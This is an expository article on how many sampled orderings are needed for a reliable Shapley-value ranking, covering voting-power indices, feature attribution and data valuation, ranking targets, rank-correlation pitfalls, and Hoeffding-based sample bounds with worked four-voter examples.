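# How many sampled orderings a Shapley-value ranking needs

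## Shapley values, sampled orderings and voting power

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the worth of a joint result among the players who produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and a year later he and the economist Martin Shubik used it to measure the voting power of each member of a committee. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to score how much each feature of an input, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, contributed to a model's prediction. They also use it to score how much each training example contributed to the performance of the trained model.

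An exact Shapley value averages over every order in which the players could arrive. Twenty players can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so practitioners average over a random sample of them. The resulting scores have sampling error, so a ranking based on them can change from one run to the next. How many orderings a dependable ranking needs is a statistical question, and voting power is the clearest place to start because a small example fits on a page.

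### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

A cooperative game has n players that share the credit, such as voters, input features or training points. Any subset of the players is a coalition, including the empty set and the full set N. The value function v gives each coalition a number, such as 1 for winning a vote and 0 for losing it.

An ordering is a permutation of all the players. It helps to picture them entering a room one at a time. When player i walks in on a coalition S, the worth of the room changes from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}), and the difference is the player's marginal contribution in that ordering. The Shapley value φᵢ is this marginal contribution averaged over all n! orderings π:

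φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ]

Here Pᵢ(π) stands for the set of players who come before i in π.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the quantity as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The randomness has a particular shape. Many orderings put the same coalition S in front of player i, since the members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders and the players who follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. As Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, explain, counting these gives a second formula for the same number, a sum over all coalitions that leave i out:

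φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value gives every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 the same total weight, 1/n. The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed for voting in 1965, instead gives every coalition of the other players the same weight. Medium-sized coalitions therefore count for more in its average, because there are more of them.

Shapley's rule is provably the only one that satisfies four conditions at once: if the empty coalition is worth nothing, the players' values add up to v(N); two players who make the same difference to every coalition have equal values; a player who never makes a difference has value zero; and a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's values in each.

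### A four-voter game worked in full

In a weighted voting game each voter has a fixed number of votes, and a coalition wins (v = 1) if its votes reach a quota and loses (v = 0) otherwise. *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui, 2021) uses the example of a quota of 50 and four voters with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes. In each ordering the voters arrive one by one, and the pivot is the voter whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The pivot's marginal contribution is 1 and everyone else's is 0, so a voter's Shapley value is the share of orderings in which that voter is the pivot. In voting games this value is called the Shapley–Shubik index.

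Four voters have 24 orderings, six for each choice of first arrival. If voter 1 comes first, the total is 40 and any second arrival reaches the quota, so voters 2, 3 and 4 are each the pivot twice. If voter 2 comes first, the total is 30, and voter 1 or voter 3 reaches the quota by arriving next. If voter 4 arrives next instead, the total is only 40 and the third arrival is the pivot. Working through the remaining cases the same way gives the full count.

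| First to arrive | Voter 1 is pivot | Voter 2 is pivot | Voter 3 is pivot | Voter 4 is pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (40 votes) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 (30 votes) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 3 (20 votes) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 4 (10 votes) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All 24 orderings | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

The coalition formula gives the same answer. Voter 2 turns three losing coalitions into winning ones, {1}, {3} and {3, 4}. For coalitions of one or two members, |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! equals 2, so these three account for six orderings. Voter 1 has five such coalitions, voter 3 has three and voter 4 has one. The Banzhaf values divide these counts by eight, the number of coalitions the other voters can form, which gives 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. They add up to 3/2, so unlike the Shapley–Shubik indices they do not split a fixed total.

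Voters 2 and 3 have the same index, although one has 30 votes and the other 20, because the extra ten votes never change the outcome. The other two voters can form four coalitions: nobody, voter 1, voter 4, or both. Adding voter 2 to any of these gives the same result as adding voter 3. A voter with more votes never has a smaller index than a voter with fewer, but their indices can be equal, so a list sorted by votes would wrongly rank one of these two above the other.

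### Two value functions from machine learning

For a model's prediction, the players are the features of one input, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, defined v(S) as the expected prediction given those features minus the expected prediction given none, so the empty coalition has value zero. Their smallest example is a model that computes the logical OR of two binary inputs, both equal to 1. If either input is known, the output must be 1. If neither is known and all four combinations are equally likely, the expected output is 3/4. Each feature alone therefore has value 1/4, and so does the pair. In either ordering, the first feature added contributes 1/4 and the second contributes nothing, so each Shapley value is 1/8. Earlier explanation methods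 hid one feature at a time. Hiding either input here leaves the output at 1, so those methods scored both features as irrelevant.

A model needs some number for an unknown feature, and the choice of that number is part of the definition of v. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common conventions. In earlier work, Štrumbelj and Kononenko retrained the classifier on each subset of features, so they didn't have to fill anything in. They gave this up because it required the original training data and tied the explanation to one learning algorithm.

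When the players are training points, computing v(S) requires retraining the model. Here v(S), called the utility, is the performance of a model trained only on the points in S, such as its accuracy on held-out test examples. Scoring training points this way is one form of data valuation.

The two settings use the same formula but need enormously different amounts of computation. An evaluation is one computation of v for one coalition, and it is the natural unit for measuring this work. In a voting game, an evaluation is a sum and a comparison. For a prediction, it is a run of the model, or many runs if v is itself an average over stand-in values. For training data, it is an entire training run.

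### The sampling estimator

The standard way to estimate Shapley values follows the ordering formula directly:

1. Draw an ordering of all n players, each of the n! being equally likely.
2. Compute v for the empty coalition.
3. Add the players one at a time in the drawn order. Compute v after each arrival, and record the change as the marginal contribution of the player who has just arrived.
4. Do this for M independent orderings, and average each player's M recorded changes.

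Suppose the first ordering drawn for the four voters is 3, 2, 4, 1. The running totals are 20, 50, 60 and 100, so v goes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, starting from the empty coalition. Voter 2 is the pivot and scores 1; the others score 0. If the next two orderings are 1, 4, 2, 3 and 4, 3, 1, 2, the pivots are voter 4 and then voter 1. After three orderings the estimates for voters 1 to 4 are 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 1/3. Voter 4, the weakest of the four, is level with voter 1, and voter 3 is last with an estimate of 0. The method is working correctly, but three orderings are a very small sample.

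The estimator is unbiased for every M and every value function. A random ordering gives each of the n! marginal contributions of player i with equal probability, so the expected contribution is exactly φᵢ, and the average over M orderings has the same expectation. Unbiasedness guarantees only that errors cancel over many repeated runs. The error of any one run typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many orderings.

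Unbiased scores for every player can still produce an unreliable ranking. Voters 2 and 3 have equal indices, and their estimates are right on average, but a sample ranks one above the other whenever their pivot counts differ, and chance determines which one comes first.

One ordering takes n + 1 evaluations of v and updates the estimates for all n players. The value of the coalition after one player joins is also its value before the next player joins, so one evaluation serves both contributions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this halves the number of evaluations compared with computing every contribution separately. If v is deterministic, the empty and full coalitions need evaluating only once across all orderings, so M orderings take M(n − 1) + 2 evaluations. The contributions in any one ordering add up to v(N) − v(∅) because the intermediate terms cancel. The estimates therefore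 always sum to the right total, however small the sample, and if one player's share is overestimated, the others' combined share is underestimated by the same amount.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm samples each feature separately. For feature i, it draws an ordering and a random instance from the feature space, then builds two inputs that differ only in feature i. Both inputs take the values of the instance being explained for features before i in the ordering, and the random instance's values for features after it. The difference between the model's outputs on the two inputs is one sampled contribution. The algorithm makes fresh draws for every feature. Each sample takes two model runs, so m samples for each of n features take 2mn runs. With 20 features and 1,000 samples per feature, that is 40,000 runs. Sharing 1,000 orderings across all features would give each feature the same number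 of contributions in 21,000 runs.

Sampling orderings separately for each feature also loses the cancellation, so the estimates need not add up to the total they are meant to divide. But it lets the user take more samples for features whose contributions vary widely and fewer for the rest. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed this refinement but left it to later work.

### Why nobody simply computes the exact values

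In the coalition formula, every coalition's worth has a nonzero weight in every player's value. If v can be any function, skipping even one coalition leaves the values undetermined, so an exact calculation takes 2ⁿ evaluations. That is 16 for the four voters, about a million for 20 features, about a billion for 30, and a 302-digit number for 1,000 training points.

Some games have enough structure that their exact Shapley values are easy to compute. *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) studies games in which the players are the nodes of a network and a coalition is worth the total weight of the links inside it. Each link's weight goes to whichever of its two ends arrives later in the ordering. Each end arrives later in half of all orderings, so a player's value is half the total weight of its links.

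Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley–Shubik index of a weighted voting game is #P-complete, even though these games look simple. This places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, and nobody knows a method for such problems whose running time stays manageable as the input grows. Matsui and Matsui's *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* gives proofs that even two yes-or-no questions are NP-complete: whether the smallest voter has any power, and whether the two largest voters differ in power. Ranking the voters requires answering the second kind of question for every pair of neighbours on the list.

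Ushioda and colleagues note that no efficient method can approximate the index even to within a constant factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Such an estimate would have to be zero for a powerless voter and positive for one with a tiny amount of power, so computing it would answer the NP-complete question of whether the smallest voter has any power. Sampling avoids this barrier because it controls the absolute error, and an estimate with an absolute error of 0.01 cannot distinguish an index of zero from one of 0.0001.

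The hardness matters in practice when the weights are very large numbers. Matsui and Matsui describe an exact method that counts coalitions by size and total weight. Its running time per voter grows as n²q, where n is the number of voters and q is the quota. For the United States Electoral College, with 51 players (the states and the District of Columbia) and a quota of 270, n²q is about 700,000, and a program of this type computed all the indices in a few minutes on a 1990s workstation. The method works because a coalition affects the indices only through its size and total weight. Neural networks and training runs don't allow such a summary of their inputs.

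### From the Electoral College to SHAP

In 1960 Irwin Mann and Shapley, at the RAND Corporation, used random orderings to estimate voting power in the Electoral College, in a memorandum titled *Values of Large Games, IV*. According to Matsui and Matsui, the scheme that worked best for Mann and Shapley singled out one state, put the others in random order, rotated that order through all its cyclic shifts, and inserted the state at every position in each shift. With five players, a single random draw yields 20 related orderings, and the estimate stays unbiased.

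Two years later Mann and Shapley (1962) computed the same indices exactly in *Values of Large Games, VI*. The results agreed with the sampled ones and confirmed a systematic bias in favour of the larger states. Matsui and Matsui's figures for the electoral votes of the 1990s show the same pattern. The largest state held 54 of the 538 votes (10.0%) and had an index of 10.8%, while a state with three votes held 0.56% of the votes and had an index of 0.54%.

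Mann and Shapley were interested in one voting game. Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada turned sampling into a general method for cooperative games in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Their procedure works for any value function, drawing orderings with replacement and averaging the marginal contributions. "Polynomial" refers to the number of evaluations, which for a fixed number of orderings grows in proportion to n instead of 2ⁿ.

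Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended that algorithm by drawing the stand-in values for the unknown features in the same random step as the ordering. This avoided a second exponential sum in their definition of v. They tried the method on eight types of classifier and 23 data sets. Most explanations took under a minute on a laptop of the time, but explaining one prediction of a boosted model took more than an hour for a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features.

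The approach reached a wide audience through Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They had presented an earlier version of the argument, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation techniques all express a prediction as a sum of contributions from the features, and that game theory gives a single solution for the whole class. They called the resulting scores SHAP values. One of the methods they introduced, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values without sampling orderings, by fitting a weighted regression to the worth of many coalitions. Random orderings remain the usual baseline, and Mitchell and colleagues used them in 2021 to test methods for choosing better orderings.

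## Deciding what a reliable ranking means

The number of orderings a ranking needs depends on how it will be used. A lender that turns down a loan in the United States has to tell the applicant the main reasons, but the order of those reasons matters less. A scientist who predicts disease from genes wants a shortlist of genes to study next. Someone who pays the suppliers of training data according to their Shapley values needs the values themselves. In the same game, a few hundred orderings may be enough for one of these aims, while no number is enough for another.

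### Five targets

Write φ₍ₖ₎ for the kth highest true Shapley value. One possible target is that all n estimates lie within ε of the true values. This concerns the values and promises nothing about ranks. Four other targets concern ranks:

- the full order: all n players come out in the order of their true values;
- the top k in order: the k players with the highest values come first, correctly ordered;
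- the top k as a set: the same k players come first, in any order;
- an ε-approximate top k: k players, none of whom has a true value more than ε below φ₍ₖ₎.

The last definition comes from *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023), which was written with loan rejections in mind. Its (ε, δ) version requires the condition to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

The definition restricts only the players on the list. For the four voters with indices 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12 and k = 2, the second-highest value is 1/4, so the list {2, 3} passes even with ε = 0, although it omits the strongest voter. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses a measure that also covers omitted players, the inclusion–exclusion error. It is the smallest ε for which every listed player has a value of at least φ₍ₖ₎ − ε and every omitted player has a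 value of at most φ₍ₖ₎ + ε. For {2, 3} it is 5/12 − 1/4 = 1/6.

### From a gap to a tolerance

Suppose player i's true value exceeds player j's by a gap Δ, and both estimates are off by less than Δ/2. Then

φ̂ᵢ > φᵢ − Δ/2 = φⱼ + Δ/2 > φ̂ⱼ

so the two players come out in the right order. The halfway point between the true values separates the estimates. The errors have to be strictly smaller than Δ/2, since two errors of exactly that size could produce a tie.

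Each ranking target implies a tolerance for error in the estimated Shapley values. To recover the full order, the estimates must distinguish every pair of neighbours in the true ranking, so the smallest gap between neighbours sets the tolerance. For the top-k set, only the gap between ranks k and k + 1 matters, because swaps within the top k or below it don't change the set.

The ε-approximate target needs no gap. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, each of the true top k has an estimate of at least φ₍ₖ₎ − ε/2. A player whose value is more than ε below φ₍ₖ₎ has an estimate below that level, so it ranks below all k of them. By the same argument in reverse, a player whose value is more than ε above φ₍ₖ₎ always has one of the k highest estimates. Estimates this accurate therefore never produce a list like {2, 3}, although the definition would accept it.

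| Target | Errors that guarantee it | In the four-voter game |
|---|---|---|
| Every value within ε | at most ε | possible for any ε above 0 |
| Full order | below half the smallest gap between neighbours | no strict order exists |
| Top k in order | below half the smallest of the first k gaps | below 1/12 for k = 1; no strict order for k = 2 or 3 |
| Top k as a set | below half the gap between ranks k and k + 1 | below 1/12 for k = 1 or 3; no unique set for k = 2 |
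| ε-approximate top k | at most ε/2 | possible for any ε above 0 and any k |

Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of orderings, so resolving a gap one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many orderings. Suppose five features have values 0.30, 0.20, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.01. The second and third features differ by 0.09, and the third and fourth by 0.01. Finding the top three therefore takes about 81 times as many orderings as finding the top two, and about as many as finding the full order.

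Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, tested the set of top features and their order separately on neural networks trained on five data sets. One of their procedures keeps sampling until a statistical test confirms the result. With a 10% failure probability and a limit of 50,000 samples, it could confirm the set of the top five features on inputs from all five data sets, but it could not regularly confirm their order on any data set. On the German Credit data set, at a 5% failure probability, their check of finished explanations could not confirm the single top feature on more than a quarter of the inputs.

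The half-gap condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the order is still correct if both estimates are too high by the same amount. Kolpaczki and colleagues approximate the probability that i and j come out in the wrong order after M rounds of sampling as Φ(−√M · Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two players' marginal contributions in one round. For voters 1 and 2, this difference is +1 in 10 of the 24 orderings, −1 in 6 and 0 in 8, so σ is about 0.80. With Δ = 1/6, the chance of a wrong order is about 15% after 25 orderings and 2% after 100.

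Mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, depends only on how much each player's own contributions vary, not on whether two players' errors are correlated. Kolpaczki and colleagues compared two sampling methods with nearly identical mean squared errors and found that one had a clearly smaller inclusion–exclusion error. A method that estimates all the values well is therefore not necessarily the best for finding the top k.

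### When there is no order to find

The gaps between consecutive Shapley values in the four-voter game are 1/6, 0 and 1/6. Once the error in every estimate is below 1/12, the estimated ranking puts voter 1 first and voter 4 last. Voters 2 and 3 have equal values, so sampling more orderings cannot show that either ranks above the other.

A sampled ranking rarely shows the tie between voters 2 and 3. After M orderings, their pivot counts are exactly equal with probability close to 1/√(πM), which is about 6% for 100 orderings and 0.6% for 10,000. Sampling more orderings brings the two estimates closer together, but it also makes the ranking more likely to put one voter above the other.

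A definition of success has to allow for ties. Kolpaczki and colleagues call a set of k players eligible if no other set of k has a larger total Shapley value, and they accept any eligible set as correct. For k = 2, the eligible sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Kolpaczki and colleagues score a list with two measures. Binary precision is 1 for an eligible set and 0 otherwise, so its average over many runs estimates the probability of a fully correct answer. Ratio precision is the largest share of the list that belongs to a single eligible set. The list {2, 3} has a binary precision of 0 and a ratio precision of 1/2.

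If either order of tied players counts as correct, the smallest nonzero gap between Shapley values sets the tolerance for the full order. The user doesn't know this gap in advance, and sampling cannot distinguish a tie from a gap far smaller than the sampling error. Ties also occur outside voting games, for example between two identical training points.

### Why rank correlation can mislead

Researchers often judge a short run by its rank correlation with a longer reference run. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's is based on the share of pairs that the two rankings order the same way. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) uses that share directly, as the probability that the rankings agree on a random pair.

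Both measures give every position the same weight, so in a long list they can stay high even when the top features are wrong. Suppose a run with few orderings ranks 100 features and swaps the true top five with the next five, keeping the order within each group. Every feature in its top five is then wrong, yet the two rankings agree on 99.5% of pairs and Spearman's coefficient is 0.9985. With only 20 features, the same mistake gives 87% agreement and a coefficient of 0.81.

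A ranking can also have a low Spearman coefficient when its top features are right. Suppose five of the 100 features matter and the other 95 have values so close to zero that sampling puts them in random order. Runs that get the top five exactly right then have an average Spearman coefficient of only 0.14. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) tested estimators on 15 explanation tasks with 8 to 101 features. On tasks with 60 or more features, Spearman's coefficient and the share of the top five found could disagree, which they attributed to features with very small Shapley values.

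Weighted versions of these measures give more weight to mistakes near the top. In an example from *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026), the weights for four positions are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Swapping the first two items then adds 1/4 to the weighted Kendall distance, and by the same calculation swapping the last two adds 1/64. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) describes a drawback of weighting, which is that two unrelated rankings no longer score zero on average. A score of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect by chance.

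For a shortlist, counting how many of the top k the two runs share is simpler. This count ignores the order within the list, and a harmless swap between near-tied items at the cutoff can still lower it. The inclusion–exclusion error avoids that problem but needs accurate reference values.

The reference run has sampling error too. Voters 2 and 3 have equal Shapley values, so if the reference run happens to put voter 2 above voter 3, about half of all later runs will disagree with it on that pair, however many orderings they use. Each disagreement counts as an error on one of the six pairs.

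### Ranking by absolute value

Voting indices are never negative, but a feature's Shapley value is negative when the feature lowers the prediction. A lender explaining a rejection wants the features that pushed the score down most. Many other users want the features with the largest effect in either direction, so they sort by absolute value.

The gap conversion still works when ranking by absolute value. Taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart, so an estimate within Δ/2 of the true value has an absolute value within Δ/2 of the true absolute value. But the gap must now be the gap between absolute values. For example, features with values 0.10 and −0.10 are 0.20 apart in a signed ranking but tied in an absolute one.

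Ranking by absolute value affects features near zero most. Suppose feature A has a true value of 0, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 from run to run. Feature B has a true value of 0.02, and its estimates hardly vary. A ranks above B in about 34% of runs in a signed ranking, but in about 69% in an absolute ranking, because a large error in either direction now raises A's score. A's absolute score averages 0.04 instead of 0, so it is biased upward. Sampling more orderings reduces this bias, but averaging over more inputs does not. Many global importance scores are the mean absolute Shapley value over a data set, so if A's true value is zero on every input, its global score stays near 0.04 however large the data set is.

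Goldwasser and Hooker ranked features by absolute value in their experiments, but their tests assume normally distributed estimates, and the absolute value of a normal variable is not normal. They flipped the sign of each negative estimate and treated the result as normal. This is a good approximation for a feature whose estimates nearly all fall on one side of zero, as those of a leading feature usually do. It is weakest for features close to zero, which matter only when the ranking has to include them.

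### The exact ranking can change too

All the targets so far compare a sampled ranking with the exact Shapley ranking for one value function. Sampling more orderings cannot show whether the exact ranking would hold under a reasonable change in that function, which is a separate question.

The values that stand in for unknown features can change a Shapley-value ranking even when there is no sampling error. Suppose a model adds two features, and an input has the values 3 and 2. If the stand-in for an unknown feature is 0, the Shapley values are 3 and 2, so the first feature ranks higher. If the stand-ins are the features' averages, say 2.5 and 0.5, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5, so the second feature ranks higher. A single ordering gives the exact values in both cases because each feature contributes the same amount in every ordering.

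The same thing happens with real models. *φ-Table* (2025) applied six Shapley-based ranking methods, which define the value function in different ways, to one type of neural network and found that their top fives could differ noticeably.

Retraining the model changes the value function as well. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained the same kind of model with a different random seed and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. The cause is correlated features. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, equally good credit models can rely on either one. They proved that in such cases no ranking can at once reflect the model it explains, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. If two trained models give a pair of features opposite orders of importance, a ranking that stays the same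 must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the pair unordered.

They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which kept reversals below 1%, and reporting features of equal average importance as tied. The average is better for a researcher who wants to know which variables matter in general, but a lender explaining a decision needs the ranking for the model that made it, even if another training run would have given a different one.

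If two value functions differ by at most η on every coalition, each marginal contribution differs by at most 2η, and so does each Shapley value. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* for a small network that scores sets of sentences, so that a system can drop unhelpful text before a language model reads it. They concluded that the top-k set does not change if the gap Δ between the Shapley values at ranks k and k + 1 exceeds 4η, and that the number of orderings needed grows in proportion to 1/(Δ − 4η)².

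The factor of 4 is cautious, because the gap between two players changes by at most 2η. The gap is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the coalitions S of the other players, and each of these differences changes by at most 2η. With Δ = 0.10 and η = 0.02, the formula from Chen and colleagues requires 25 times as many orderings as with η = 0, and the tighter bound requires about 2.8 times as many. When the gap is smaller than 2η, the two value functions can give the players opposite exact rankings, and sampling more orderings for either function only makes its own ranking more certain.

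## Choosing the number in advance from the voting-power bounds

Once a user has chosen an error tolerance, they can use probability theory to calculate how many orderings to sample before drawing any. Voting games are the easiest case because every ordering has exactly one pivot. For a given voter, each ordering is a yes/no trial of whether that voter is the pivot, and the probability that they are is their Shapley–Shubik index. Estimating the index from M orderings is therefore the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from M tosses.

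In *Approximating power indices* (2009), Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues used this fact to calculate how many samples guarantee a given accuracy. Mann and Shapley had no such guarantee for their 1960 simulations of the Electoral College, because the inequality behind the guarantee was not published until 1963.

### One voter

Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality in 1963, and his collected works reprint the paper, *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994). Take M independent trials whose results lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the expected result. The average p̂ of the M results satisfies

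P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Mε²)

The proof bounds overestimates and underestimates separately. Let D be the total by which the M results exceed their expected sum, so an overestimate of ε or more means D ≥ Mε. For any positive λ, this is the same event as exp(λD) ≥ exp(λMε). By Markov's inequality, its probability is at most the expected value of exp(λD) divided by exp(λMε). Because the trials are independent, that expected value is a product of M factors, each at most exp(λ²/8), so the probability is at most exp(Mλ²/8 − λMε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2Mε²). Underestimates have the same bound, and adding the two gives the factor 2.

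Setting the right-hand side equal to the failure probability δ and solving for M gives

M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this is 18,445 orderings. Reducing δ adds far fewer orderings than reducing ε. Going from a 5% to a 0.1% chance of failure roughly doubles the number, to about 38,000. If the marginal contributions can lie anywhere in an interval of width r, instead of being 0 or 1, the number is multiplied by r², which becomes important for models.

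A common alternative is to treat the average as normally distributed, as Castro, Gómez and Tejada did in 2009. For the same ε and δ, this requires at most 9,604 orderings. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues objected that the normal approximation is exact only as M goes to infinity. For a finite sample, its error cannot be quantified without knowing the distribution of the contributions. Bachrach and colleagues rejected it for a related reason: a small error in each voter's failure probability accumulates when a ranking combines many voters. Hoeffding's count is roughly twice as large, but it holds for every game and every M.

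### All voters at once

A ranking needs all the estimates to be accurate in the same run. Bachrach and colleagues obtain this from the union bound, which is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each of n estimates fails with probability at most δ/n, then the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Putting δ/n in place of δ gives

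M ≥ ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

For the 51 voters in the Electoral College, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 38,104 orderings, about twice the number for one voter.

The union bound holds even when the errors are dependent, as they are here because the voters' estimates always add up to 1. One set of orderings can therefore serve every voter. Bachrach and colleagues counted fresh samples for each voter, which would mean about 1.9 million samples for 51 voters. Maleki and colleagues noted that reusing each ordering for all players leaves the bound unchanged. *Monte Carlo Methods for the Shapley–Shubik Power Index* (2022), a later version of the paper that supplied the four-voter game, proves the all-voter count with shared orderings.

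The logarithm of n in this formula comes from the method of proof. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) gives an argument that avoids it. We number the voters from 1 to n in any way and record the pivot's number in each sampled ordering. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with ln(2/δ)/(2η²) orderings, the share of orderings whose pivot is numbered i or lower is within η of its true value for every i, with probability at least 1 − δ. A voter's index is the difference between two neighbouring shares, so its error is at most 2η. Choosing η = ε/2 gives 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² orderings for any number of voters.

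At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that is about 73,800, and the union bound gives a smaller number until the committee has 64,000 members. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) removes the logarithm for a much wider class of games, where v can be any bounded function. Its method bounds the square root of the sum of squared errors, and therefore the largest single error, with a number of evaluations that grows as n · ln(1/δ)/ε². But the constants are so large that, for a game with outcomes 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives fewer evaluations than the union bound only beyond about 10³⁰ players.

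### From the bound to a ranking

Errors below half the gap Δ keep two players in the right order, so substituting ε = Δ/2 into the all-voter bound gives

M ≥ 2 ln(2n/δ) / Δ²

In the four-voter game, voter 1 leads by 1/6. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 366 orderings to identify the top voter. The bound is very cautious here, because after 366 orderings the actual chance that voter 1 fails to come first is about one in ten thousand, well below the allowed one in twenty.

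The formula needs the gap, which the user doesn't know. Bachrach and colleagues' own ranking procedure works without it:

1. Choose M, and compute the half-width ε that the all-voter bound allows for that M.
2. Give each voter the interval from φ̂ᵢ − ε to φ̂ᵢ + ε, where φ̂ᵢ is the estimated index.
3. Sort the voters by the centres of their intervals, and accept the ranking if no two intervals overlap.

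With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its voter's true index. When that happens, any two intervals that do not overlap are in the same order as their true indices. A user can therefore accept those comparisons and leave the others open.

Suppose 1,000 orderings of the four-voter game give estimates of 0.41, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.09. The half-width is 0.05. Voter 1's interval runs from 0.36 to 0.46 and voter 4's from 0.04 to 0.14, and neither overlaps any other interval. The intervals for voters 2 and 3 run from 0.21 to 0.31 and from 0.19 to 0.29, so the procedure does not rank these two voters against each other. Their true values are both 1/4, so their intervals overlap whenever both contain the true value, however many orderings the user draws.

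Guaranteeing that two intervals separate takes four times as many orderings as the gap formula gives, which for voter 1 means 1,462 instead of 366. Intervals separate only when the estimates differ by more than 2ε. Each estimate can be off by up to ε, so the estimates can be 2ε closer together than the true values, and guaranteed separation requires ε below Δ/4. With exactly 366 orderings, the intervals of voters 1 and 2 separate in only about half of all runs, although the estimates are almost always in the right order. The guarantee also assumes that the user fixes M beforehand. Checking for overlap repeatedly and stopping at the first separation makes a false separation more likely.

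### When the errors add up

Some users need more than a limit on the largest error. Suppose a fund pays out money in proportion to the estimated indices. The fraction of the money that goes to the wrong voters is half the sum of the absolute errors, a quantity called the total variation distance. It also equals the largest error in the combined index of any group of voters, so it matters to someone who wants to compare blocs. The bound for plain sampling is

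M ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

The proof again uses yes/no trials, this time recording whether each ordering's pivot belongs to a given group. The share of orderings where it does is the group's combined index, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each group as it does to a single voter. The union bound runs over all 2ⁿ groups and only has to cover overestimates, since underestimating one group means overestimating the group of everyone outside it. The total failure probability is therefore at most 2ⁿ · exp(−2Mε²), and the logarithm of 2ⁿ gives the term proportional to n.

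For 51 voters, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 191,700 orderings, five times the 38,104 that keep every single index within 0.01. The difference is not only a weakness of the proof. Canonne shows that the expected total variation distance is at most ½√(n/M), which is 0.018 for 51 voters and 38,104 orderings. Canonne also states that the number of orderings must grow in proportion to n when the shares can be any probability distribution and the sampled outcomes are the only information. This limit does not apply to weighted voting games in which many voters have equal weights, because an algorithm that uses the known order of the weights has fewer distinct indices to estimate.

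### Why a fixed tolerance misleads

The all-voter bound grows slowly with n. At ε = 0.01, it requires 38,100 orderings for 51 voters and 53,000 for 1,000. But the same ε is less informative in larger games, because Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 1 and so average 1/n. With 51 voters the average is about 0.02, and an error of 0.01 is half of it. With 1,000 voters the average is 0.001. Reporting zero for every voter, without sampling any orderings, would then be within 0.01 for everyone whose index is below 0.01, which could be the whole committee.

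The tolerance therefore has to shrink as n grows. If ε is a fixed fraction c of the average index, then ε = c/n and the bound becomes n² ln(2n/δ)/(2c²). For c = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 voters, the bound is about 21 million orderings.

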